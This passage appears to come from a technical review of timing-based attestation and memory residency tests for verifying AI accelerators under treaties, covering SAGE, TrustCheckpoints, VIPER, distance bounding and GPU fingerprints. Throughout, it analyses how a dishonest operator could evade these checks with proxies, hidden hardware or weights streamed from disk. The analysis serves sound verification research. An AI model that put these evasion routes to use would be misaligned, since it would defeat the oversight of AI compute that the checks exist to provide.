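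Before 2013, designers mostly argued that their schemes were secure because nobody had found a faster way to cheat. Armknecht and colleagues (2013) set out conditions under which security could be proved, but did not build a working system. According to Doku and Dinda, these conditions include memory contents that cannot be compressed, hash-like building blocks that behave as ideal random functions, and limits on how much time the cheater has. Gligor and Woo (2019) went further by proving how much time and memory a particular calculation needs in a detailed model of a computer.

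### SAGE on the A100

SAGE brought the Pioneer approach to GPUs. Ivanov and colleagues published it as a preprint in 2022 and at the USENIX Annual Technical Conference in 2023. The verifier is an enclave on the server's CPU. An outside party first checks the enclave through the CPU maker's attestation. The enclave then sends the A100 the verification function and a separate challenge for each multiprocessor (a group of computing cores). It times the checksum and compares the result with its own calculation.

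An attacker could do extra work unnoticed in many parts of a GPU, so the checksum has to keep the whole chip busy. It runs 216 blocks of 1,024 threads, two blocks for each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor has 65,536 registers for its 2,048 threads, so every thread gets 32. If added code needs more registers than are free, some values spill into shared memory, where access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4. However, the description of the tested version accounts for only about 25 of the 32 registers, so the checksum may not use all of them.

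Memory reads create another gap, because each takes 250 to 500 cycles and the thread would normally wait. SAGE has the thread do arithmetic for the checksum in the meantime, and other threads fill the remaining cycles. Threads run in groups of 32 called warps. A multiprocessor can hold 64 warps and issue instructions from four of them in each cycle, so 16 warps compete for each slot. If a warp has *X* useful cycles and *Y* waiting cycles, the other warps can fill all the waiting time as long as

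*Y* ≤ *X* × (64/4 − 1) = 15*X*

A read that leaves a warp waiting for 250 cycles therefore needs at least 17 cycles of useful work to go with it. A cheat can also gain time by removing instructions that don't affect the result, such as the jump from the end of the loop to its start. The designers tried to prevent this by writing out as many repetitions of the loop as the instruction cache could hold, but they found this level of control very difficult without NVIDIA's help.

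The table shows the four versions they measured. The last column is the time that the verifier's CPU took to compute the expected result.

| Version | Average time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time on AMD / Intel CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checksum, 428 instructions | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| The same with one added instruction | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| Self-modifying code, 8,342 instructions | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s / 47.0 s |
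| Self-modifying code with an inner loop | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

Adding an instruction that did nothing increased the running time by 0.7 per cent, more than the 0.2 per cent expected from its share of the loop. Even so, the fastest altered run was only 0.2 milliseconds above the threshold. The experiment shows that the GPU had no free slot for that instruction at that point in the loop, but it doesn't show that the checksum code is the fastest way to compute the result.

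The 2022 preprint argues that the computation cannot be optimised further because it already runs at the GPU's peak speed. But a program can keep every part of a chip busy and still do unnecessary work. The 2023 version of the paper is more careful, and suggests Gligor and Woo's method for anyone who wants provable guarantees.

A more serious gap is that SAGE defends against memory copy attacks with self-modifying code, but the timing margin comes from a version without it. Self-modifying code uses the current checksum value to rewrite one of its own instructions in each pass, so an attacker with two copies has to keep changing both. The A100 runs the new instruction only after the loop has pushed the old one out of a 128-kilobyte cache. The loop therefore has to be much longer, and a quarter of the chip's capacity sits idle waiting for instructions.

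In this version, an added instruction is only one in 8,342. If it takes a proportional share of the run time, it accounts for about 16 microseconds of the 0.1309-second run. The basic checksum's time varied between runs by 0.9 milliseconds, more than 50 times that amount. Ivanov and colleagues report no attack test for this version and acknowledge that the large loop makes added instructions harder to detect. The inner loop restores full speed, but an Intel enclave would then need 39 minutes to check one answer. Nobody has yet shown the complete defence and the narrow timing margin working together on a GPU.

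It is also unclear how much of the buffer the checksum covers. Ivanov and colleagues calculate a 0.85 per cent chance that 2.5 million random reads miss a given integer in a buffer of 524,288 four-byte integers, and call that chance negligible. At that rate, the checksum would miss about 4,500 integers. But elsewhere they give the buffer's size as 524,288 bytes, a quarter as much, which would reduce the chance to about five in a billion.

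### Who SAGE is meant to stop

The enclave needs the GPU's exact model, number of cores, memory architecture and clock speed. In the 2023 version, Ivanov and colleagues justify this by assuming that the user or a trustworthy cloud provider manages the hardware, and that attackers work remotely and can change only software. They also assume that no attacker can use undocumented features of the GPU.

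The 2022 preprint allows the attacker physical access to the server, but not to the inside of the GPU chip. It also assumes that the checksum runs on the fastest GPU available, since a faster one nearby could do the extra work in time. The 2023 version no longer lists this assumption, but still advises checking the GPUs from most to least powerful.

An arms-control verifier can't make these assumptions without further checks. SAGE was designed for an honest owner who wants to detect an intruder, but under a treaty the owner is the one suspected of cheating, and may have changed the hardware before the inspectors arrived.

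### TrustCheckpoints

TrustCheckpoints, by Doku and Dinda, implements Gligor and Woo's theory on an inexpensive circuit board. It is the closest of these systems to a residency test, because a cheater loses time by moving data to slower memory. Jakobsson's memory-printing relied on the same effect.

The device first restores a known copy of its memory, which leaves no room for anything else. It then treats the memory contents *v*<sub>0</sub> to *v*<sub>*d*</sub> as coefficients of a polynomial and computes

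*H*(*v*) = Σ (*v*<sub>*i*</sub> ⊕ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>) × *x*<sup>*i*</sup> mod *p*

Here *x* is a random number from the verifier, *p* is a prime, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The masks *s*<sub>*i*</sub> come from *k* further random numbers and keep the device from skipping memory that contains only zeros. The device uses Horner's rule, which rewrites a polynomial such as *a* + *bx* + *cx*<sup>2</sup> as *a* + *x*(*b* + *cx*), so each coefficient takes one multiplication and one addition.

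Gligor and Woo proved that in their model any program that returns the correct result needs at least

*k* + 22 words of memory and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* clock cycles

except with a probability of at most 3/*p*. With *k* = 4, for example, the limits are 26 words of working memory and 120 cycles for each word checked. Malicious code has to be somewhere, so it displaces part of the data that the calculation needs. The cheat then has to swap the two on every pass through the memory. If it moves *S* bytes to a slower memory with bandwidth *B*, the delay over *P* passes is at least

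*P* × *S*/*B*

Doku and Dinda tested this on a RockPro64 board, using one ARM Cortex-A53 core and 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory. An honest run of 500 passes took about 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. Swapping one word per pass to ordinary DRAM added about 4,000 microseconds to the run. Swapping it to a faster area of memory, normally used for communicating with other hardware, added only about 1,000 microseconds.

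All three detection rules caught every attack in 50 runs of each case. The reported false-alarm rates are less convincing. One rule flags times outside the middle 95 per cent of honest runs, so it should falsely flag about 5 per cent of them, but its reported rate is zero. Another rule's false-alarm rate reached 9 per cent for the faster area of memory.

The proof also covers only the polynomial, not the routine that generates the order of the reads. A cheat that could speed up that routine enough to save one ten-thousandth of the total time would gain back the 1,000 microseconds. In Doku and Dinda's published algorithm, each address depends only on a seed and a counter. This contradicts their argument that faster processors couldn't cheat because each address depends on the previous result. A processor that handles many reads at once, such as a GPU, could work out the addresses ahead of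 time and fetch missing data in the background. The simple A53 core has little capacity for this.

The link between device and verifier needs to be precise to less than a microsecond, and ideally to a nanosecond. The prototype fell short of this because its verifier, a Raspberry Pi Pico W, had a microsecond timer and a serial connection whose delays varied by several microseconds. Doku and Dinda therefore used 500 passes to make the difference visible. The processor also has to run at a fixed clock speed with other devices on its memory bus switched off, and a server doing its ordinary work would meet neither condition.

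Larger memories take much longer. One pass over the board's four gigabytes of DRAM took about 28 minutes. In a test of one small swap to flash storage, the average delay exceeded 200 standard deviations of the honest times. Yet one of the two statistical tests gave a p-value of 9.7 per cent. If the swap had no effect on the times, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Researchers usually require a p-value below 5 per cent. The p-value was probably this high because there were very few of these long runs.

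Doku and Dinda describe the guarantee as unconditional, meaning it needs no secret and holds regardless of the attacker's computing power. It still requires that the attacker cannot alter the hardware, the verifier's microcontroller or the link between them.

### Margins, fast checkers and known hardware

The time that cheating adds, as a share of an honest run, varies widely between these tests. The table compares them with a residency test on an H100, using the earlier figures of one microsecond for an RDMA read and 64 gigabytes per second for PCIe 5.0.

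| Test | What the cheat does | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Genuinity, rebuilt by Shankar and colleagues | hides changed code | 35–42% |
| SAGE, basic version | adds one instruction | 0.7% |
| TrustCheckpoints | swaps one word per pass | 0.01–0.04% |
| Residency, chain of dependent reads | keeps all the data on another machine | 183% |
| Residency, chain of dependent reads | keeps 1% of the data on another machine | 1.8% |
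| Residency, predictable bulk read | keeps all the data in host memory | about 5,100% |
| Residency, predictable bulk read | keeps 1% of the data in host memory | none |

A prover that moves all its challenge data loses far more time than one that changes a few instructions, so memory challenges should be more robust than the schemes that failed. This advantage disappears if the prover moves only a little data, because the verifier then has to work with timing margins as narrow as those of the code tests.

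Both kinds of test have to run close to the hardware's best speed. This is easier to confirm for a residency test, because a simple read of random data can't be faster than the memory itself, while it is very hard to prove that a checksum has no shortcut. The best H100 read rate in Manjunath and Ramachandra M's tests was about 3,060 gigabytes per second, or 91 per cent of the rated speed. If the rating is accurate, no prover can finish the read more than about 9 per cent sooner. A probe that also hashes the data can't be checked this simply, because the hash might have a shortcut.

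A verifier needs to know the hardware at least as exactly when checking data as when checking code. Shankar and colleagues exploited the possibility that a machine's clock was faster than declared. An owner could similarly hide a faster link to host memory or extra HBM. A verifier that assumes PCIe 5.0 on a machine with Grace Hopper's link would overestimate the delay for missing data about sevenfold. Timing alone can't reveal the faster link if the prover slows it down during calibration, so the inspectors have to identify the hardware another way.

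### Time of check and time of use

A device can change after a test and before anyone relies on the result. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Designers of code tests have tried to close it by making sure the code they have just checked stays in control.

Kennell and Jamieson required the computer to stay in contact with the server after passing the test. If it lost contact for long enough that someone could have paused it and extracted its secrets, it had to be tested again. An attacker could also alter data outside the checksum before the test and exploit it afterwards, so their kernel checked some of this data, such as the addresses of its interrupt routines, before resuming normal operation.

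In SAGE, the GPU and the enclave use the checksum result as a short-lived secret to agree on an encryption key. The GPU then accepts only commands that carry proof of this key. It starts the user's program directly from the verified code, so an intruder cannot start something else in between. The user's program must also occupy the entire GPU, because otherwise an intruder could run its own work on the idle parts. Many ordinary AI programs would probably not fill the GPU at every moment.

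Even then, verified code can misbehave if it contains a bug. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that SAGE checks a GPU program only when it is loaded. They cite Guo and colleagues, who showed that malicious input can overflow a GPU program's memory and redirect its execution without changing the code the checksum covers. WarpGuard detects this by recording the path the program takes through its code. But it relies on the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's software, all of which a dishonest owner could replace.

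Unlike code attestation, a residency test leaves no verified code in control of the GPU, so the prover can overwrite the challenge data once the GPU has answered. If a chain of reads takes 0.35 seconds and the verifier sends one every minute on average, it observes the memory for about 0.6 per cent of the time. The verifier could install a verified program on the GPU to guard the data between challenges, but the result would then depend on code attestation working when the machine's owner is the adversary, a case that SAGE's designers excluded.

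## Answers that come from another device

Finally, a residency test assumes that the device under test produced the answer itself. Timing can't confirm this, because a prover with a second accelerator can pass the verifier's question to that machine and send back the result as its own. A device used this way is called a proxy.

### Sending the data or sending the answer

A proxy can send the missing data to the device under test, which then computes the answer. The timing gaps calculated so far are mostly for this case. The proxy can instead hold a full copy of the challenge data, compute the answer itself and send back only that.

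The question and the answer are both small compared with the data. In the test by Monfared and colleagues, the GPU combines all its results into one digest, which is 32 bytes long if the hash function is, for example, SHA-256. Even a question containing a thousand random numbers of 32 bytes each would cross a 25-gigabyte-per-second network port in 1.3 microseconds. The table shows how much time a proxy in a neighbouring server adds if an RDMA round trip takes one microsecond.

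| What the proxy sends | Amount | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| All the data for a bulk read | 60 GB | 2.4 s |
| Every item in a chain of a million reads | a million separate replies | 0.65 s |
| The finished answer | 32 bytes | a few microseconds |

If forwarding the question to another device adds five microseconds, that delay is 70,000 times shorter than the 350-millisecond gap on the H100, and a verifier could not detect it over an ordinary network. A longer chain of reads doesn't help, because each extra read adds a round trip only if the device has to fetch the data. A prover that forwards the question needs one round trip for the whole chain.

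The proxy can also be far away. If the verifier tolerates a delay of 50 milliseconds, an equally fast proxy could be up to 5,000 kilometres away by optical fibre. For a chain of reads, the proxy doesn't have to be a GPU, because an ordinary processor takes less time to read its own DRAM than an H100 takes to read its HBM. A server with two terabytes of DRAM could hold different challenge data for each of 33 accelerators and answer for any of them sooner than an honest H100 would.

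Monfared and colleagues rate their residency test as highly resistant to outsourcing. Their measurements support this rating for a prover that keeps the data in host memory and has the same GPU read it from there, but not for a proxy with its own copy in fast memory.

### VIPER and the shortest path to a proxy

*VIPER* (Li, McCune and Perrig, 2011) studied proxies inside ordinary PCs. Network cards, disk controllers and keyboards have small processors that run their own firmware, and malware can hide there. In 2008, the researcher Triulzi put malware on a network card and used it to plant code in the PC's graphics processor. In VIPER, the PC's main processor sends each device a timed checksum test. Because many of these devices are slow, an infected one can get the right answer from a faster device and still reply in time.

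The main processor tests the fastest device first to prevent devices in the same PC from helping one another. Each device keeps running the verified code until the processor has tested all the others, so it can't answer for a slower one.

This doesn't stop a proxy that an infected device reaches over the network. Li and colleagues calculate the delay such a proxy causes as

*T*<sub>extra</sub> = *T*<sub>send</sub> + *T*<sub>return</sub> − *T*<sub>comp</sub>

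The first two terms are the times to reach the proxy and to get its answer back. *T*<sub>comp</sub> is the time an honest device needs for the computation. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the proxy computes the answer instantly. If the round trip takes one millisecond and the honest computation takes 0.3 milliseconds, the proxy's answer is 0.7 milliseconds late. If the honest computation takes five milliseconds, the proxy can answer four milliseconds early.

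The computation therefore has to take less time than a round trip to the nearest possible proxy. Li and colleagues expect a proxy on the internet to be at least a millisecond away, but they warn that someone with physical access could connect one much closer. They split the checksum into many short rounds because a single short round can't cover all the code.

They also found a way to make the proxy send more data. The checksum produces several values, but the device has to return only one, which the main processor reveals just before the reply is due. An infected device then has no time to request that value from the proxy, so the proxy must send all of them in advance.

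A bulk read on an H100 fails VIPER's condition by a wide margin, because reading 60 gigabytes takes at least 18 milliseconds and a proxy in the same cluster is microseconds away. The condition is too pessimistic here, since no real device can read 60 gigabytes instantly, but a faster GPU is a realistic threat. A Blackwell GPU reading 8,000 gigabytes per second would finish in 7.5 milliseconds. That leaves about 10 milliseconds for the round trip, enough for a proxy 1,000 kilometres away to answer as quickly as an honest H100.

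Li and colleagues assume that the PC's operating system is trustworthy during the test and that nobody has changed the hardware, for example by adding memory. An accelerator's owner could violate both assumptions.

### Distance bounding

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, introduced the method that Bursuc and colleagues later used for memory erasure. The verifier sends a single bit, the other party immediately returns a bit, and they repeat this many times. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance *d* satisfies

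*d* ≤ *c* × (*T* − *T*<sub>min</sub>)/2

where *c* is the speed of light, *T* the measured time and *T*<sub>min</sub> the shortest time in which anyone could work out the reply. If a proxy can compute the reply one microsecond faster than the verifier thinks, it can be 150 metres farther away. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* therefore considers the method feasible only with very short messages and no computation during the exchange beyond simple logical operations on a bit.

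A memory challenge needs at least one read. An H100 takes 353 nanoseconds for a read, and a processor with fast DRAM might take 70. That leaves 283 nanoseconds for signals to travel to the processor and back, so it could answer from 42 metres away, which is far enough to be in another row of racks. A chain of a million reads increases this distance to 42,000 kilometres, which is farther than any place on Earth is from the verifier.

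The verifier therefore has to choose between two kinds of test. A long test lets a distant verifier detect slow memory, but it also gives a proxy enough time to answer. A test with one read per round leaves a proxy hardly any time, but the clock has to be close to the accelerator.

Bursuc and colleagues chose short rounds, in which each reply is only a lookup. They point out that replies can be longer than one bit, citing a protection against relay attacks on payment cards that times 32-bit packets.

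On a server, a probe attached to the PCIe link might receive a reply from the GPU's own memory in about 0.9 microseconds, if the link adds 500 nanoseconds to the HBM read. A proxy reached by RDMA would add at least 0.8 microseconds. With jitter of around 80 nanoseconds, the probe could distinguish the two, and a thousand rounds would take about a millisecond. But the software on the GPU would have to add almost no delay. The probe might avoid this software, since Li and colleagues note that a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. A neighbouring GPU on NVLink would be harder to detect, because its reply may arrive sooner than one sent by RDMA.

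The original method is also vulnerable to collusion. In *Distance-bounding proof of knowledge protocols to avoid terrorist fraud attacks*, Bussard and Bagga (2004) explain that Brands and Chaum left one attack unsolved, in which a distant cheat works with an accomplice close to the verifier, for instance by giving it the answers in advance. An AI data centre's owner controls both the distant machine and the nearby one, so a verifier has to expect this attack.

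Random questions about a large block of data largely solve the problem. To be ready for every question, the accomplice would have to store all the possible answers, which take up as much memory as the data itself. Bursuc and colleagues prove a result that covers this kind of collusion. They also show why the questions must stay unpredictable. In an earlier protocol, the prover could work out which data it would not need for later questions and delete it.

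### The GPU-class fingerprint

Monfared and colleagues try to limit which devices can serve as proxies. Their method relies on computers rounding numbers during a calculation, which means the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different GPU models use different routines and orders for the same calculation, so their results differ slightly. Two other groups, whose research the study cites, found that these differences are stable for a given model.

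In the proposed test, the GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers on a standard input. It arranges the data in several ways to trigger different routines. The accumulated rounding errors form a list *E*, which the GPU hashes with the function BLAKE2b:

*R*<sub>GPU</sub> = BLAKE2b(*E*)

This value is the fingerprint. The GPU uses it as a key to generate a mask for each block of challenge data, and combines the two:

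masked block *j* = block *j* ⊕ mask *j*

A GPU of another model gets a different fingerprint, so its masked data is wrong. The masking also forces the GPU to read every block.

However, if the layers and the input are always the same, the fingerprint is too. A prover could compute it once on an H100 and give it to any other device, which could then produce the right masks. Monfared and colleagues themselves say that the fingerprint is not a secure binding.

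The verifier could send a new input each time, but other hardware might then imitate the H100's rounding. According to Cankaya, different hardware can reproduce an accelerator's exact results, given the order of the operations. His emulator is a proof of concept that he hasn't optimised for speed. The verifier would therefore also need to set a deadline too short for the fastest possible emulator to meet.

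Even a perfect version of this check would accept answers from another GPU of the same model. Monfared and colleagues state that the rounding differences don't distinguish individual GPUs, and that their threat model allows such outsourcing.

Given this concession, the verifier can conclude from a passed test at most that some H100 within reach holds the data, but not which one. If an operator claims to have 1,000 H100s loaded with agreed data, it may not matter which of them answers a particular question. It does matter if an inspector wants to know that one accelerator in rack 4 has no free memory, because that accelerator could be running a forbidden job while an identical one in rack 9 answers for it.

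A secret key in each chip would distinguish the intended device from another one, but the verifier would then have to trust the vendor's keys. A key also doesn't show where the chip is. *Catching the Cuckoo* (2017) describes an attack on computers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds such keys. A user tries to check a public kiosk with a smart card, but the kiosk is an imposter that forwards the card's challenge to the genuine kiosk, whose TPM answers correctly. Forwarding adds a delay, but the user can detect it only if it stands out from the normal variation caused by network collisions, the processor's scheduling, the smart card and the load on the TPM.

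### Challenging every device at once

A verifier can accept that any declared accelerator might answer for any other, and try to leave no spare memory on any of them by filling them all and challenging them at the same time. A device that answers for another then has no room for the other's data unless it gives up some of its own.

Each device needs different challenge data, because otherwise a single proxy could answer for many devices. An H100 can have about 9,000 reads of 128 bytes in progress at once, so it could run thousands of separate chains through the same data with little slowdown.

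The verifier also has to challenge neighbouring devices at almost the same time. An accelerator can receive 60 gigabytes over NVLink in 0.13 seconds, so if the challenges are 0.2 seconds apart, the prover could use the interval to load the data that the second device should already hold. Even a gap of about two milliseconds is long enough to move one gigabyte.

For a full memory wipe, this means all the machines stop work at the same time. A weekly 43-minute wipe would take up 0.4 per cent of the machines' time, not counting the time to reload software and models. A weekly 24-hour wipe that included disks would take up 14 per cent. Amodo has no method yet for wiping the memory in network switches.

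### Cutting or limiting the links

The verifier can also stop a proxy by disconnecting the machine under test, as Cankaya suggests. But the machine can't serve customers or take part in a larger training run during the test, and someone has to check that no hidden connection remains.

Cankaya proposes monitoring that lets the machines keep working, with a closed perimeter around each pod and network taps on the links that cross it. In principle, the declared work should let an auditor explain all outgoing traffic. A forwarded challenge would be unexplained traffic, but the auditor could miss it because it might be only 32 bytes long and the auditor checks only random samples of the record. A prover that moves gigabytes of challenge data is much easier to catch.

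A prover might also use a hidden channel, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That limit could be enough to stop a proxy, because at one kilobit per second, forwarding a 32-byte question and returning a 32-byte answer takes half a second, longer than the 350-millisecond gap on the H100. The verifier can increase the delay by asking for longer answers, much as VIPER does. A one-kilobyte answer would take eight seconds over the hidden channel, but an honest accelerator could send it almost instantly.

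Such a perimeter could also prevent an outside proxy from getting the challenge data. Sending it 60 gigabytes at one kilobit per second would take 15 years. But if the accelerator generates its data from a seed, as in Amodo's wipes, the proxy needs only the seed to generate its own copy, and a 32-byte seed would leak in about a quarter of a second. Truly random data is safer, as long as the verifier's device produces it inside the perimeter. If the data came from outside, the prover could copy it before it entered.

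The defences against hidden channels still need development. Cankaya wants all the added verification equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Manufacturers make existing high-security power filters in small numbers, and assemble and test them mostly by hand.

### A probe beside each server

A machine could still act as a proxy for another in the same pod, because machines in a pod need fast links to one another. To tell them apart by timing, the verifier would need a probe near each one.

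As of June 2026, Cankaya knew of nobody who had compared answer times for data in the tested server with those for data in another device, at any network level. Neither Monfared and colleagues nor Doku and Dinda made this comparison, though someone else may have done so since. A convincing demonstration would place the data first in the tested server and then in its nearest neighbour, give the prover the fastest available link, and show that the two sets of answer times don't overlap while the network is busy.

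The number of probes depends on how precisely the verifier needs to locate the data. For 100,000 accelerators in servers of eight, one probe per server means 12,500 probes. Cankaya expects one probe per NVLink-connected group of accelerators to cost far less than the monitored hardware. Groups of 32 would need only 3,125 probes, but those probes might not be able to distinguish between accelerators in the same group. Each probe also needs random numbers that the prover can't predict, a way to report to the verifier, and protection against tampering.

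Inspectors would also have to check which machine is at the other end of each cable. Bursuc and colleagues assume the verifier can identify the device in some other way, such as by looking at it. Identifying the device is easy when it is a small gadget on a table but takes more work in a hall full of identical servers.

### Treating a pod as one domain

The verifier can avoid most of these probes by treating the whole pod as one response-time domain. It then checks only whether the pod holds all the data, not which accelerator holds which part.

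The verifier must then account for all the memory that can be read in time to answer, including host memory if the test is a single chain of reads. For example, a pod of 32 servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte H100s and two terabytes of host memory, has about 20 terabytes of HBM and 64 terabytes of host memory. If the verifier supplies only enough filler for the HBM, the prover can keep all the filler in host memory, have the CPUs answer, and use every H100 for something else. To prevent this, the verifier must either fill the host memory too, which takes longer and stops more of the pod's work, or use a bulk read that the CPUs can't answer fast enough.

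### Hardware outside the count

A simultaneous challenge works only if the verifier knows about every device that could answer. An undeclared accelerator receives no filler, so it has room for a copy of another device's data and can answer in that device's place while every declared accelerator appears full. SAGE has a similar limitation because it assumes that no faster GPU is available to help.

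If the test requires the full HBM bandwidth, the prover gains little computing power. It needs roughly one hidden H100 for each declared one it frees, and it could have used the hidden one for the forbidden work directly. The swap may still be worthwhile if the declared accelerators have better links to one another, which a large training run needs. A hidden Blackwell GPU is more useful as a proxy because it has enough bandwidth to read two H100s' data in the time allowed for one.

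Hidden hardware is much more useful when the verifier runs only one chain of reads on each accelerator. One hidden server with two terabytes of DRAM could then free 33 accelerators, so about 30 servers could free 1,000. The verifier can prevent this by running thousands of chains at once on each accelerator, because the chains together need more bandwidth than a server's DRAM can supply.

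## What a passed test shows about compliance

Even if the verifier knows that the challenge data is in the right accelerator's memory, whether this shows compliance depends on what the rules forbid. A memory test limits how much memory is left for other work and, indirectly, how fast some of that work can run. It doesn't count operations, which some rules are based on. For example, US Executive Order 14110 temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes.

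### An accelerator that must stay idle

Suppose a treaty requires an operator to leave an 80-gigabyte H100 unused, and the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of its memory with random data. The other 20 gigabytes can hold a model with 7 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, this model takes up 14 gigabytes and leaves 6 for intermediate results. If the operator compresses the weights to four bits each, a model with 30 billion weights fits in 15 gigabytes.

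Training takes more memory than running a finished model. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient (which shows how training should change it), and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. At that rate, 20 gigabytes is enough to train a model with about 1.25 billion weights, not counting memory for intermediate results.

These limits apply to a single accelerator. If 10,000 supposedly idle accelerators are still connected to one another, their free memory adds up to 200 terabytes, enough by the same measure for more than 12 trillion weights. Even if the verifier fills 99 per cent of each memory, 8 terabytes remain, enough for 500 billion weights. A training run spread so thinly would lose a lot of time exchanging data, but the memory test wouldn't prevent it. The verifier should therefore also disconnect the accelerators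 from one another.

The filler doesn't slow the arithmetic units either. With or without it, 10,000 accelerators that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second could in principle perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 116 days.

If nobody needs the accelerators at short notice, cutting their power and guarding the switch is simpler than running a residency test, which requires them to stay on.

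### Running a model from outside HBM

An operator can get around the limit on free memory by loading a model's weights piece by piece from host memory or a disk. How much this slows the model depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it processes each time it goes through its weights. For each token, the model uses a weight for about one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so each byte copied allows about one operation per token. With *n* tokens per pass, the link limits the accelerator to

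operations per second ≈ *B*<sub>link</sub> × *n*

Sending the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-weight model to an H100 over PCIe 5.0, at 64 gigabytes per second, takes about 2.2 seconds. When the model is generating a single reply, it produces one token in that time and uses less than a ten-thousandth of the H100's computing power. If each pass processes about 16,000 tokens, the link delivers the weights as fast as the H100 can use them. On Grace Hopper, about 2,200 tokens are enough.

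A chatbot writes each reply one token at a time, so it would need to run about 16,000 conversations at once to reach that number over PCIe. But a model that reads long documents can process thousands of tokens in one pass. Training does too, although it also has to move gradients over the link. Monfared and colleagues call the loss of speed a "built-in deterrent" to hiding a large model. It should deter someone who wants to run a covert chatbot much more than someone who wants to process text in bulk.

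In *Memory-Sovereign Inference*, Stepanek (2026) ran a model with 80 billion weights on a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3090, by reading the weights from a solid-state drive. The compressed model took up 48 gigabytes, more than the card's memory and the permitted host memory combined. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has 512 small networks called experts, and each token needs only a few of them. The program kept up to 64 recently used experts per layer on the card and fetched the others as needed.

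The model processed a 32,768-token prompt in 86 seconds, about 380 tokens per second. It reached this speed because thousands of tokens shared each pass through the weights. It then generated its reply at 9.8 tokens per second, and all 64 tokens matched those from a run that fetched every expert afresh. These speeds come from a single run whose prompt repeated the same text four times, so they may not be typical. In a separate comparison on five programming tasks, a different model that fitted in memory finished about five times as fast.

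The card never used more than 13.2 gigabytes of its memory. A similar program would therefore fit in the 20 gigabytes that a 60-gigabyte challenge leaves free on an H100. To prevent this, the verifier would have to fill or disconnect the server's disks as well as its host memory.

### An accelerator licensed to serve one model

A rule may instead let the operator use an accelerator only to serve one approved model. Suppose the model's weights take up 70 of the 80 gigabytes, and the verifier regularly asks timed questions about them. Passing doesn't show that this model produced the replies customers received, because a smaller one could run in the remaining 10 gigabytes.

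The operator can also change the model's behaviour without changing the weights the verifier asks about. One common method is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that may take up less than a gigabyte and whose effect is added to that of the original weights. Cankaya's example of such a rule also covers scaffolding, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Most of that software can run on the CPU, where a test of the accelerator's memory doesn't detect it.

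According to Cankaya, the hardest case to detect is one where the operator secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign. The weights are the ones the verifier expects, so a memory test gives the same result for lawful and unlawful use.

The verifier can't fill the remaining 10 gigabytes, because an honest operator needs them for the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for each conversation. This cache changes with every token, so the verifier doesn't know its contents beforehand. In principle, the operator could commit to the contents by sending a hash, and an auditor could later recompute the cache from the recorded conversations and check it against the hash. The memory challenge would then cover everything on the accelerator, but it would depend on records and re-execution. Cankaya lists as an open problem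 the design of a challenge protocol that handles enough kinds of data for the accelerator to operate mostly normally.

### Keeping data out of the next job

A third kind of rule concerns what happens between jobs. An operator might stop a declared training run at an agreed limit and secretly continue it later from the saved weights. The operator might also do a little hidden training during each of many declared jobs and save the result each time. In both cases, the hidden work needs data from an earlier job.

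The verifier can break this chain by having the operator wipe all the machines at the same time between jobs. The operator then loads the next job over monitored links. If the wipe was complete, everything in memory afterwards either came in over those links or was computed from data that did.

Regular wipes also limit how much a hidden training run can achieve. In Gloria Z's example, a prover that hides 1 per cent of the computation on 10,000 accelerators reaches the strict threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days. With a wipe every week, the prover has to start again after about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or 6 per cent of the threshold.

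But wipes don't cover all of a server's memory. Amodo expects to leave a gibibyte or less unwiped on each server, which could add up to about a terabyte across 1,000 servers, and a model with 70 billion weights needs only 140 gigabytes. A prover couldn't use all of that space, because the wiping program itself occupies some of it. Disks may be a larger problem, because solid-state drives contain spare memory that ordinary software can't address. If the spare memory were 7 per cent of a 15-terabyte store, a single system would have about a terabyte of it. Cankaya lists evasion through such leftover capacity as an open question.

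Wipes work much better against hidden training than against hidden use of a finished model. Training produces gigabytes of weights, which are hard to hide, while a covert request to a model may produce only a page of text, and those few kilobytes fit in almost any leftover memory.

### What reserved memory costs an honest operator

Reserving 60 gigabytes takes up three quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory. Monfared and colleagues report that the probes hardly reduce tokens per second, but the operator still can't use the reserved memory for anything else.

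For example, a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fits on two ordinary H100s, with 20 gigabytes to spare. If only 20 gigabytes are free on each, the weights alone fill seven H100s, so the operator needs at least eight. It would have to buy at least four times as many accelerators to serve the same model, far exceeding Cankaya's 10 per cent limit on the cost of verification.

The reservation's effect on a small model is less obvious. A model with 7 billion weights normally leaves 66 gigabytes of an H100 free for conversations. The reservation reduces that to 6, so the accelerator can handle only about an eleventh as many conversations of the same length at once. Someone who measures speed with a few short conversations wouldn't notice any difference.

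A smaller reservation takes less memory from the operator but leaves more room for hidden work. The verifier can avoid this trade-off by using the approved model's own weights as challenge data, or by filling the whole memory only between jobs, but either test gives weaker evidence of compliance.

### Memory challenges within a larger system

In Cankaya's proposed system, network taps are the default source of evidence and memory challenges are an optional addition. Both give the verifier only hashes, and the prover keeps the original data.

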